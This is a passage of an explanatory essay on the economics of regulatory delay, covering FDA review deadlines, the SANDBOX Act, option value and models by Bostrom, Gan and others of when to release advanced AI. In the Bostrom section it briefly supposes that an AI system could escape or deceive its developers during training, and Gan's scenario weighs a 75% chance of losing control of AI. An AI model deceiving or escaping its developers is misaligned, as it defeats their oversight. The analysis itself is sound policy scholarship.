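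FDA economists found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black-box warnings but said many were also missing from the agency's own records. After the correction, 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of the 226 others had a problem. The correction reduced the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a problem in the two groups, from about 5.3 to about 3.4.

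These percentages amount to roughly 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the near-deadline drugs had matched the 5% rate of the others, four or five of them would have had serious problems. The result therefore depends on a difference of about nine drugs over 13 years, and a few disputed warnings can change it considerably.

The 2012 paper repeated the analysis with 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the company's experience, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the year of submission. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The standard errors imply wide ranges, from about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and from about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The same drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts.

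A rushed review is one explanation. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried that the agency was rushing to finish drug labels at the end of a review. The label is supposed to specify who should take a drug and with what warnings, and many safety problems depend on these. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee.

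The near-deadline drugs may also have been harder to judge, since reviewers can approve an easy application quickly but tend to spend all the available time on a doubtful one. If difficulty alone explained the gap, drugs approved after the deadline should have been at least as troublesome, and including them in the comparison group should have narrowed the gap. But many late approvals followed a second round of review in which the company could fix what was wrong, so the comparison does not settle how much difficulty explains.

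*Time Enough for Safety*, by the FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reports that the link is neither robust nor statistically significant after correcting the data and accounting for other plausible causes. But there were so few withdrawals that a real effect of moderate size could easily fail to reach significance, so the result weakens the case against deadlines without showing that they were harmless. The evidence that deadlines changed the timing of approvals is much stronger than the evidence that they made approvals less safe.

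### What faster reviews were worth

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) examined whether the user-fee law had done more good than harm in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. The working paper behind the article, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), estimated that faster access to drugs saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

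Philipson and colleagues call the second figure an extreme upper bound. They blamed the law for every drug that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons, and they assumed that those drugs had helped nobody. Both assumptions exaggerate the harm, since some of the drugs would have reached the market under slower reviews too, and most presumably helped some of the people who took them.

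The estimated gain in life-years is less reliable than it looks, because the economists derived it from the economic value of earlier sales to patients and companies, not from a count of patients whose lives the faster reviews had prolonged. In a later summary, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18–31 billion and the safety loss at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion. For a gain of 180,000–310,000 life-years, that works out to $100,000 per life-year. The upper safety figure corresponds to about $300,000 per life-year, and at that value the same gain is worth only 60,000–103,000 life-years, the low end of which is barely more than the loss. Between $7 billion and $11 billion of the gain in the 2008 article was company profit, which is a real economic benefit but not a gain in health.

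A more serious weakness is that the economists counted the victims of withdrawn drugs using reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA, and most side effects are never reported. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, they counted 1,349 deaths. In 2005, the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues used the records of Californian patients to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks in the United States, about 44% of them fatal. The low end implies about 38,700 deaths. At the 16 years of life per death that the economists assumed, the loss from Vioxx alone was about 627,000 life-years, twice the highest estimate of the life-years gained from the law.

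An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and nobody knows whether a longer review would have kept Vioxx off the market. If the FDA would have approved it anyway, the deadlines did not cause those deaths. But if the count of deaths behind the "extreme upper bound" is too low by a factor of almost 30, that figure is not an upper bound.

### How both findings can be true

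Carpenter compared drugs with one another under the same law, while the economists compared having the law with not having it. Deadlines could make approvals issued just before them riskier and still benefit patients overall.

Suppose the law brings 100 drugs to patients ten months sooner. Ninety of them are good, and each saves 50 life-years for every month it arrives earlier, for a total of 90 × 10 × 50 = 45,000 life-years. Suppose the faster review also lets through three bad drugs that a slower one would have stopped, and each causes the loss of 10,000 life-years. The law then increases the number of unsafe approvals but still saves a net 15,000 life-years. If one of the three is as harmful as Graham estimated Vioxx to be, however, the law causes the loss of far more life-years than it saves. Carpenter and colleagues themselves accept that the net benefit of the deadlines may have been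 positive.

The 1992 law set deadlines and also used fees to pay for more reviewers, which can shorten a review without making anyone skip a step. Neither evaluation cleanly separates these effects. If the fees produced most of the speed and the deadlines produced most of the rush, Congress could keep the fees and soften the deadlines, for example by giving the FDA partial credit for decisions that are a few weeks late. The FDA began to relax its adherence to the time limits in early 2008.

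In June 2025 the agency announced national priority vouchers, which offer selected companies a decision in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. It can take longer if an application is incomplete, the trial results are ambiguous or the review is unusually complex, so the vouchers set a target rather than a binding deadline. That should reduce the pressure to approve a doubtful drug on the last day, provided reviewers feel free to use the extra time.

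Companies can qualify for a voucher by treating an unmet medical need, but also by moving production to the United States or lowering prices. Unless a drug is in short supply, where it is made has little to do with how much patients lose by waiting for it. The first approval, in December 2025, was for an American-made version of Augmentin XR, a long-established antibiotic, so it provides little evidence of how well a two-month review works for a new substance. The programme's safety record will take years to judge.

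### When silence means yes

Under the user-fee law, the FDA may lose money if it misses a deadline, but the drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. When approval is automatic, the public bears the consequence of a missed deadline instead of the agency, because a product can go on sale before its review is finished.

Before Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who kept thalidomide off the market, prevented its automatic approval by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days.

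Whether automatic approval makes sense depends on the applications that the regulator doesn't decide in time. If a wrongful approval is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold from the previous section is 80%, so approving the undecided applications is better than refusing them only if at least 80% of them would do more good than harm. A planning office that receives thousands of requests for garden sheds can probably meet that standard. An office that runs out of time on its hardest cases probably cannot, because the applications it leaves undecided are worse than average.

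The *SANDBOX Act*, a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would apply a default of this kind to AI. A company could ask for a two-year exemption from federal agencies' rules to test an AI product or offer it to consumers. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the programme. Its director would pass each completed application to the agency responsible for the rule within 14 days, and the agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If the agency sent no decision in time, the director would have to presume that the agency did not object and could proceed with the application.

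An advocacy group cited in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* describes this as an automatic waiver. Under the bill, the director "may proceed" but does not have to, so the waiver is not quite automatic. An exemption would also take effect only after the company had signed an agreement with the director and the head of the agency on how to reduce the risks. But that agreement is meant to cover the risks the agency listed in its decision. An agency that missed the deadline would have listed none, so the safeguard would be weakest in cases that nobody had reviewed.

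The bill also makes refusing an exemption more work for an agency than not responding. An agency that refuses must explain how the exemption could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and why a partial or modified exemption would not solve the problem. The company can then appeal to the director, who has 60 days to decide and can overrule the agency. The director can also apply for exemptions on the government's own initiative, and would decide the appeal if an agency refused one.

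Before this deadline, the agency must consider whether the potential benefits outweigh the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The benefits include jobs, innovation in AI and the "operational efficiency" of the applicant's own business, so a saving to the company counts even if none of it reaches customers. The definition of risk is narrower. A health and safety risk must be "likely to cause" death, injury or a substantial effect on health. Read literally, this excludes a one-in-a-million disaster, however many people it would kill. On that reading, the test favours approval even when the agency answers on time, because it counts the company's savings in full and leaves out unlikely disasters.

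After two years, the director would have to renew an exemption unless the circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement. A company could renew four times, for ten years in all. The bill would require companies to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages. But the only stated ground for revoking an exemption early is a breach of the agreement, so a company that kept to its terms could apparently keep the exemption until the next renewal even if its product turned out to be dangerous.

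Cruz has said that a sandbox, as such schemes are known, "is not a free pass". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites Utah, which opened one to all industries in 2021, and more than 50 countries that have used them for financial services. Limited trials can produce evidence that paperwork would not. This is a reason to grant exemptions, but it does not explain why an agency's silence should count in favour of one.

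The bill has not become law. LegisLetter's *S. 2750*, a tracking page from the spring of 2026, shows no action since the bill was referred to committee on the day Cruz introduced it. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets, also contained separate AI sandbox provisions, and in August 2026 a coalition of civil rights, labour and consumer groups urged the Senate to remove them, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still campaigning against Cruz's bill in September, in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

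### Can a waiting period make AI models worse?

A mandatory wait before release looks like the cautious counterpart to a deadline. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that it can backfire. The preprint models two companies that are each developing an AI system. Quality improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a better system does less harm. Whichever company releases first gets the larger share of the market, α. A company that releases at time t earns

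e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × market share

where q(t) is the quality of the system at that time, v is what customers will pay for that quality and r is the rate at which the company discounts later income.

Each company wants to wait and improve its system, but each also wants to release just before the other. This moves the release date earlier until releasing a poor system first is no more profitable than releasing a good one second. In Qi's numerical example, the first company to release takes 70% of the market and quality runs from 0 to 1. Both companies release at time 0.38, when quality is about 0.32. The best time for society is 2.64, when quality is about 0.93.

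Suppose a regulator makes companies announce that a system is finished and then wait Δ before releasing it. Qi assumes that development stops at the announcement, as it does for a drug under FDA review, which the company cannot reformulate. Qi concludes that companies would announce earlier by exactly Δ, so that they could still release at time 0.38. With a wait of 0.19, they would freeze their systems at time 0.19, when quality is only about 0.17, and the public would get a worse system on the same day than it would have without the wait.

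The equations in the preprint do not support this conclusion. If both companies face the same wait, a company that announces first at time a earns e^(−r(a+Δ)) × v(q(a)) × α. One that announces second, at a later time a′, earns e^(−r(a′+Δ)) × v(q(a′)) × (1 − α). The wait multiplies both amounts by e^(−rΔ), so it cancels out when a company compares them. Companies would announce at 0.38, when they would have released without the rule, and the public would get the same system 0.19 later. In Qi's example, systems released at 0.38 do more harm than good, so this delay would leave society slightly better off.

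The argument could still hold if one company did not have to wait. Suppose an exempt foreign rival plans to release its system in June, while a domestic company must wait three months. The domestic company would have to freeze its system in March to match the rival's date. A fixed date in the market, such as the start of a large government contract, could have the same effect. A regulator should therefore worry more about a waiting period that covers only some competitors than about one that covers them all.

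The argument depends on the assumption that quality is fixed at the announcement. Qi acknowledges this and notes that the delay would raise quality if companies could keep improving their systems during the wait. The assumption fits a drug better than an AI model. A regulator might require the model itself to stay unchanged so that its test results remain valid, but the company could still use the time to improve the filters that block dangerous requests, train its monitoring staff and fix the flaws that testers find. A rule that allowed such changes and required new tests only for the affected parts would avoid most of the problem.

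The model also leaves out the main reason for a waiting period, which is to let someone discover that a system is dangerous before the public can use it. Qi mentions this possibility and suggests that the benefit of such screening could outweigh the loss of quality. Qi instead recommends a minimum quality standard, which companies cannot meet by announcing early. Unlike a waiting period, such a standard requires a regulator who can measure whether a system is good enough, and Qi notes that the European Union has repeatedly fallen behind schedule in writing technical standards for its AI law.

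## When waiting to learn is worth what it costs

Waiting can protect users only if the regulator learns more about the product or someone improves it in the meantime. Otherwise, users lose some benefit and gain nothing. If the regulator finds a serious flaw, the wait may have prevented a disaster. Deciding whether to wait therefore requires estimating the chance of such a discovery.

Economists first worked out how to value waiting by studying land development. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied when to develop a natural area if the development can't be undone and nobody yet knows what the area is worth intact. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. An owner who leaves the land alone can still build later if the intact land turns out to be worth little. The option value of waiting is the expected gain from keeping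 a decision open until the decision-maker knows more, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

### A technology that is probably good

Suppose a new technology is good with probability 0.9, in which case it is worth 10 in the first period and 90 in all later periods together. With probability 0.1 it is bad and causes an irreversible loss of 600, whenever society adopts it. The expected value of adopting it now is

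0.9 × (10 + 90) − 0.1 × 600 = 30

The result is positive, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the technology. But if society can wait one period and learn for certain whether the technology is good, it will adopt only a good one, and the expected value is 0.9 × 90 = 81. Waiting gives up an expected first-period benefit of 0.9 × 10 = 9 but avoids an expected loss of 60.

If society waited and learned nothing, it would face the same gamble a period later, with an expected value of 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 600 = 21. Learning raises the value of waiting from 21 to 81, so the option value is 60. After subtracting the 9 lost by waiting, society is 51 better off than if it had adopted immediately. Studies differ in which of these numbers they report. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the term in its title for the net gain, 51 in this example.

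Few tests are perfect, so suppose that waiting reveals a bad technology only with probability q and never makes a good one look bad. The expected value of waiting is then 21 + 60q, which exceeds 30 when q is above 15%. Even a fairly poor test justifies the delay, because the possible loss is so large compared with one period's benefit.

The answer changes if society can reverse its decision. Suppose the harm shows up soon after adoption and stopping it limits the loss to 20. Adopting now is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, which is more than waiting is worth, even if waiting would reveal the whole truth. Adopting now remains the better choice as long as society can stop the harm before the loss reaches 90.

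| Assumption | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the truth | 30 | 81 |
| Waiting exposes half of bad technologies | 30 | 51 |
| Waiting exposes 15% of bad technologies | 30 | 30 |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 30 | 21 |
| Waiting reveals the truth, but users can stop the harm at a loss of 20 | 88 | 81 |

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If A is the value of adopting in the next period, and refusing is worth zero, then

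option value = E[max(A, 0)] − max(E[A], 0)

where E means the expected value. The first term is what society can expect if it learns A before choosing, and the second is what it can expect if it has to choose on the average. In the example they are 81 and 21. The difference is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what it has learned. It also does not depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, simply replaced uncertain future benefits with their average, which leaves the option value out.

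Few studies have measured option value in real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them. But option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. If an estimate of the cost of delay gets p or b badly wrong, a careful calculation of option value will probably not correct it.

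### What has to happen during the delay

Waiting can also be justified if it gives engineers time to fix a technology. If they used the first period to halve the possible loss, from 600 to 300, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 300 = 51, the same as with a test that catches half of all bad technologies. In either case, waiting is worthwhile if it removes more than 15% of the expected loss. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore be able to name the planned test or repair and give some idea of its chance of success.

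The same reasoning shows when to stop waiting. Suppose the later benefit of 90 arrives as 10 in each of nine periods, and each period of waiting has a 50% chance of exposing a bad technology. Waiting another period forgoes a benefit of 10 if the technology is good and avoids an expected loss of 300 if it is bad, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the odds of a bad technology are better than 10 to 300, or 1 to 30. The odds start at 1 to 9. Each period without bad news halves them, to 1 to 18 after the first and 1 to 36 after the second, at which point society should adopt the technology.

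### Deaths during the wait are irreversible too

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, though arguments from option value often treat only the new technology as irreversible. Some patients died waiting for TPA in 1987, for example. The OECD chapter raises a similar problem with climate policy. Some people have argued for postponing emissions cuts until scientists know more, because money spent on the cuts can't be recovered. But warming is also hard to reverse, and it continues while governments wait.

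The calculation already includes deaths during the wait, if the analyst counts them in full. The loss of 9 in the example is permanent. If many people would die in the first period, the benefit of early adoption might be 70 instead of 10, and adopting now would be worth 84, compared with 81 for waiting. Waiting is still better when the first-period benefit is below about 67, even though every death during the wait is final, because adopting a bad technology would kill more people.

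Some people would give deaths from delay a lower weight, arguing that the disease kills the patients and the regulator merely fails to save them. Their opponents reply that forcibly stopping a surgeon from operating harms the patient, and that banning a cure is similar. An analyst can accommodate either view by changing the weight on b, although most patients would find the argument for a low weight hard to accept.

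### Harms that only use reveals

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a different objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people discover most dangers, and most remedies, through trial and error. A rule that forbids any trial until it is proved harmless prevents the discoveries that would make later trials safer. In the example, q may be close to zero as long as nobody uses the technology.

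Delaying a drug for further trials may reveal little about its rare side effects. A trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Repeating the trial for another two years would not help much, but a year of ordinary use by a million patients would produce around 100 cases.

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) found that the case for delaying AI adoption depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn mainly from real use, faster adoption generally becomes more attractive because it reveals problems sooner. The argument is stronger when society can reverse the adoption.

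There is a middle course between full adoption and waiting. Suppose that only use can reveal whether the technology in the example is bad, and that society first releases it to a tenth of its users. If harm is proportional to use, a bad technology then causes a loss of 60 instead of 600. The expected value is

0.9 × (1 + 90) − 0.1 × 60 = 75.9

The trial is far better than adopting the technology fully (30) or waiting without learning anything (21). Most people who favour learning from use would presumably be happy with it, and so would many who favour caution.

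However, this works only if the harm is proportional to use. If one user could cause the whole disaster, for example by making a contagious pathogen, a limited release would still risk the full 600 and would be worth only 21.9. A developer also cannot stop the trial after publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because other people can keep copies. Trial and error works well for dangers that appear early and in small amounts, but poorly for tail risks, where the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself.

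### Growth, learning and extinction

Several economists have built these considerations into models of AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the risks of misuse over time, and that some parts of the economy cannot give up the technology once they depend on it. They conclude that society should adopt it slowly at first and speed up as it becomes more confident. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly.

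*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) calls this learning by waiting, and the process in Gans's model learning by doing. The two papers disagree mainly about where knowledge comes from. Both kinds of learning probably matter for AI. For instance, researchers can test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology in a laboratory, but it would be hard to learn how chatbots affect lonely teenagers before any of them use one.

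Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves out learning and asks how much extinction risk faster growth is worth. In a simple version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction, and society chooses how many years to run it before switching it off. Wellbeing is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's, so after T years of growth it is 6 + 0.1T.

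Each additional year of AI adds 0.1 to wellbeing but carries a 1% risk of extinction, which makes the expected loss 1% of total wellbeing. After T years, total wellbeing is 6 + 0.1T, so the gain equals the expected loss when 0.01 × (6 + 0.1T) = 0.1, which gives T = 40. By then, people consume about 55 times as much as they do today, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%.

This answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If people are more averse to risk, and their wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, then wellbeing is still 6 today but can never exceed 7. The best time to stop is then after about four and a half years, with an accumulated risk of about 4%. Even infinite wealth would not justify a risk above one in seven. Nobody knows the right curve precisely enough for us to tell from the model whether the tolerable risk is nearer 4% or 33%.

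AI might also help people live longer, and extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. Bostrom (2026) reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Jones found society could tolerate a much higher risk if AI reduced mortality. The risk in Jones's basic model is the same every year, so that model gives no reason to pause and make the technology safer, but Bostrom's own model does.

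### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make extinction risk from AI an academic subject, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The patient may want to wait for a better surgeon but could die before one arrives. Bostrom sees a similar danger in delaying superintelligence, because about 170,000 people die every day and he expects it to be able to cure ageing.

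He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If ageing stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the probability that AI kills everyone. This is true when x is below about 97%.

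The more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year, and looks for the launch date that maximises the life expectancy of people now alive. The table shows how long the delay should be for several starting risks and rates of progress, according to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
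|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

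Bostrom's equations also imply how much risk people should accept on the day of the launch. They should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the annual death rate now (0.025), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (0.0007) and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the answer is 19%. People who followed this rule would accept almost a one-in-five chance of human extinction, because waiting another year would expose them to a 2.5% chance of dying first and lower the AI risk by only about two percentage points.

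These results depend heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom mentions the possibility that superintelligence adds only 20 years to life expectancy, which lowers the break-even risk for an immediate launch from 97% to 33%. Putting the same 20 years into the formula for timing lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 19% to 6%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to almost 11 years. Someone who doubts that AI will soon cure ageing can therefore accept Bostrom's method and still favour a long delay.

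Other changes matter less than one might expect. If people value future years 3% less for each year they have to wait for them, the best wait at a 20% starting risk and 10% progress rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. Bostrom also allows for people's reluctance to toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. With a moderate dislike of such gambles, the best wait becomes 1.1 years.

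### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Safety research may go faster once the dangerous system exists and researchers can examine it. In Bostrom's fuller model, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after developers have a system ready to launch, at 25% a year for the following year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause at that stage is often between a few months and a few years, and it can even be worth speeding up the earlier work to reach that stage sooner. Bostrom summarises the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers move quickly until the system is ready and then pause before launching it.

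He then adds safety tests, so option value matters again. The decision-maker does not know how dangerous the system is, and a riskier system is more likely to fail each test. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 years because they identify systems that are safe enough to launch. In another, they lengthen it from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. The tests raise expected wellbeing by about 3% in the first scenario and 4% in the second, but only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision.

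The advice to hurry at first depends on the assumption in Bostrom's model that all of the AI risk comes at launch, so a finished system that nobody has deployed is harmless. If a system could escape or deceive its developers during training and testing, developing it would be dangerous too. A company that had hurried might also find that its competitors had kept up and that it could not pause without falling behind. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead.

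Bostrom is wary of government-imposed pauses for reasons besides the benefits they would delay. A pause that comes too early may make people less willing to accept a later one that would do more good. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers may make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ends. These outcomes are plausible, but Bostrom does not estimate their probability, and he presents his analysis as one input to policy, not as a recommendation.

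### The people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's calculation includes only people who are alive now. If humanity died out, the loss in his model would be the remaining years of life of about eight billion people, and would not include the generations who would have followed them.

Including future generations can reverse the conclusion. Suppose humanity could otherwise last another million years. A year's delay would then lose about a millionth of that future, so it would be worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction by as little as one in a million. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays could be justified in theory if they made extinction less likely. He had planned to include future generations in the 2026 paper but left them for later work because the text had become so long.

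In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration while ignoring its assumptions. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. He thinks this view may be one component of a more complicated ethics, and that it is worth finding out what each component implies. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it also means the 19% figure can't be taken as an estimate of the risk Bostrom considers acceptable, all things considered.

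Voters and governments give existing people much more weight than people who might live in a million years, so the calculation is fairly close to ordinary politics. But most people care about their grandchildren, and many would mind the end of humanity for reasons unrelated to their own life expectancy. If the future gets even a small weight, an immediate launch is best in fewer cases. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), a similar earlier analysis, found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, while selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to accept larger risks.

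Among people alive today, the old and the seriously ill gain most from an early launch, because they may not live to see a late one. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer system. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date, since they have less to lose. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the overall direction of Bostrom's argument abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead*, he describes Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and compares his own hope of reaching 65 with the prospect of dying in an AI catastrophe first.

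### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Bostrom assumes the decision-maker knows how fast safety research reduces risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also wants development never to fall more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

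In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developers working at full speed need 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, and the probability of losing control of AI along the way is 75%. A laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and safety research.

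Without any safety research, the risk from simply operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. The laboratory would have to halve that risk 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, and the laboratory devotes all its computing power to it, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the halvings take more than 30 months, and no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay.

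Gan also constructs a policy that does keep them, provided that research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The laboratory spends the first 12 months on safety research alone and then follows the full-speed schedule a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, it can meet the schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half and keep using the rest for safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

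The most useful finding here is that two reasonable-sounding promises can be incompatible, depending on a number nobody has measured. The 8% and 75% figures are much less informative, since they follow from the forecasters' judgements and from Gan's assumptions about how knowledge gained on early models carries over to later ones. The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule and that the danger ends when the final system is complete.

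Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for this kind of catastrophe. If the full-speed risk were 5%, a regulator could lower the ceiling in proportion and keep the same policy. Customers would still lose 13% of their services to avoid a much less likely disaster. Gan does not put the lost services and the reduced risk on a common scale, so the paper leaves open whether the trade is worth making.

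A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), uses the same scenario to examine competition. Three laboratories racing one another finish in 18 months, whereas a common rule that served their joint interests would extend the work to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Slowing down helps because safety research reduces every later risk. If the research achieved nothing, a slower pace would add danger, since people would spend longer with each risky model. The 69 months is not necessarily the best pace for society, because the calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the harm that a catastrophe would do to anyone other than the laboratories.

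### Speed limits that change with the evidence

A regulator may also be unsure what a company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo, two economists at MIT, model a company that decides in each period how widely to use a technology and cannot reduce its use later. The technology is either good or bad. The company learns at least as much about it as the regulator does. It is also more eager than society to take risks, either because it does not bear all of the harm or because it would gain disproportionately from success.

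In one comparison of every kind of tax, cap and fine, each judged by its worst result across all the ways the company might learn, an adaptive speed limit does at least as well as any other policy. The regulator sets a maximum level of use for each period, raises it as reassuring evidence arrives, and lets the company choose any level below it. To set the limit, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows itself.

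The main idea of the proof is that the regulator loses nothing by letting the company expand more slowly than the limit allows. A company that always expands to the limit follows exactly the path the regulator would have chosen. If the company goes more slowly, it must have a reason, such as private evidence of danger or a wish to keep its options open. Since the company is less cautious than society, anything that makes it hesitate should worry society at least as much, so the regulator doesn't need to know the reason.

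The limit has another advantage over a fixed pause. A regulator that announces a two-year pause may want to abandon it after six months of good test results, and companies will plan for that. When the technology can take only a limited number of levels, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive limit is the only policy that both gives the best worst-case result and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. Their proof covers technologies that become safer over time as well as those that people only learn more about.

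They do not say how high the limit should be. To calculate it, a regulator would need the probability that the technology is bad, the size of the harm and the speed of learning, which are the hardest numbers to find for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. Three years without a disaster is useful evidence against common harms, but much weaker evidence against a catastrophe with a yearly probability of 1%, which would probably not have happened yet anyway.

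The assumption that companies are more willing to take risks than society also doesn't always hold. It holds for a developer that would keep the profits from winning the race but share the blame for a catastrophe with its competitors. A vaccine maker, however, earns only a small part of what its vaccine is worth to the public, so it may bring the vaccine to market too slowly. Limits on the speed of development can restrain the developer, but they can't correct the vaccine maker's delay.

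## Laws that require the cost of caution to be weighed

Regulators seldom calculate an option value before they decide to wait. If they weigh the cost of caution at all, it is usually because a statute or presidential order requires them to. These requirements differ greatly in strength. A duty to consider requires officials to think about a cost but lets them decide how much it matters. A duty to publish requires them to estimate the cost and publish the estimate, which critics can then challenge. A net-benefit test forbids them to act unless the benefits of acting exceed, or at least justify, the costs.

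Suppose an agency wants to restrict a solvent. The restriction would cost users $100 million, with a 40% chance of preventing $400 million of harm and a 60% chance of preventing none. Under either a duty to consider or a duty to publish, the agency can restrict the solvent or leave it alone, but a duty to publish also requires it to print the figures. A net-benefit test allows the restriction because the expected benefit is 0.4 × $400 million = $160 million, which exceeds the cost. The agency could still lose in court if the judges asked whether the benefits would *probably* exceed the costs, because there is a 60% chance that they would not.

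The burden of proof matters most when nobody has good evidence. Without it, a solvent can stay on sale if regulators have to prove that it is dangerous, but not if the manufacturer has to prove that it is safe. American law puts the burden on the manufacturer for new drugs, but for decades it put the burden on regulators for chemicals already in use.

### New demands on old reactors

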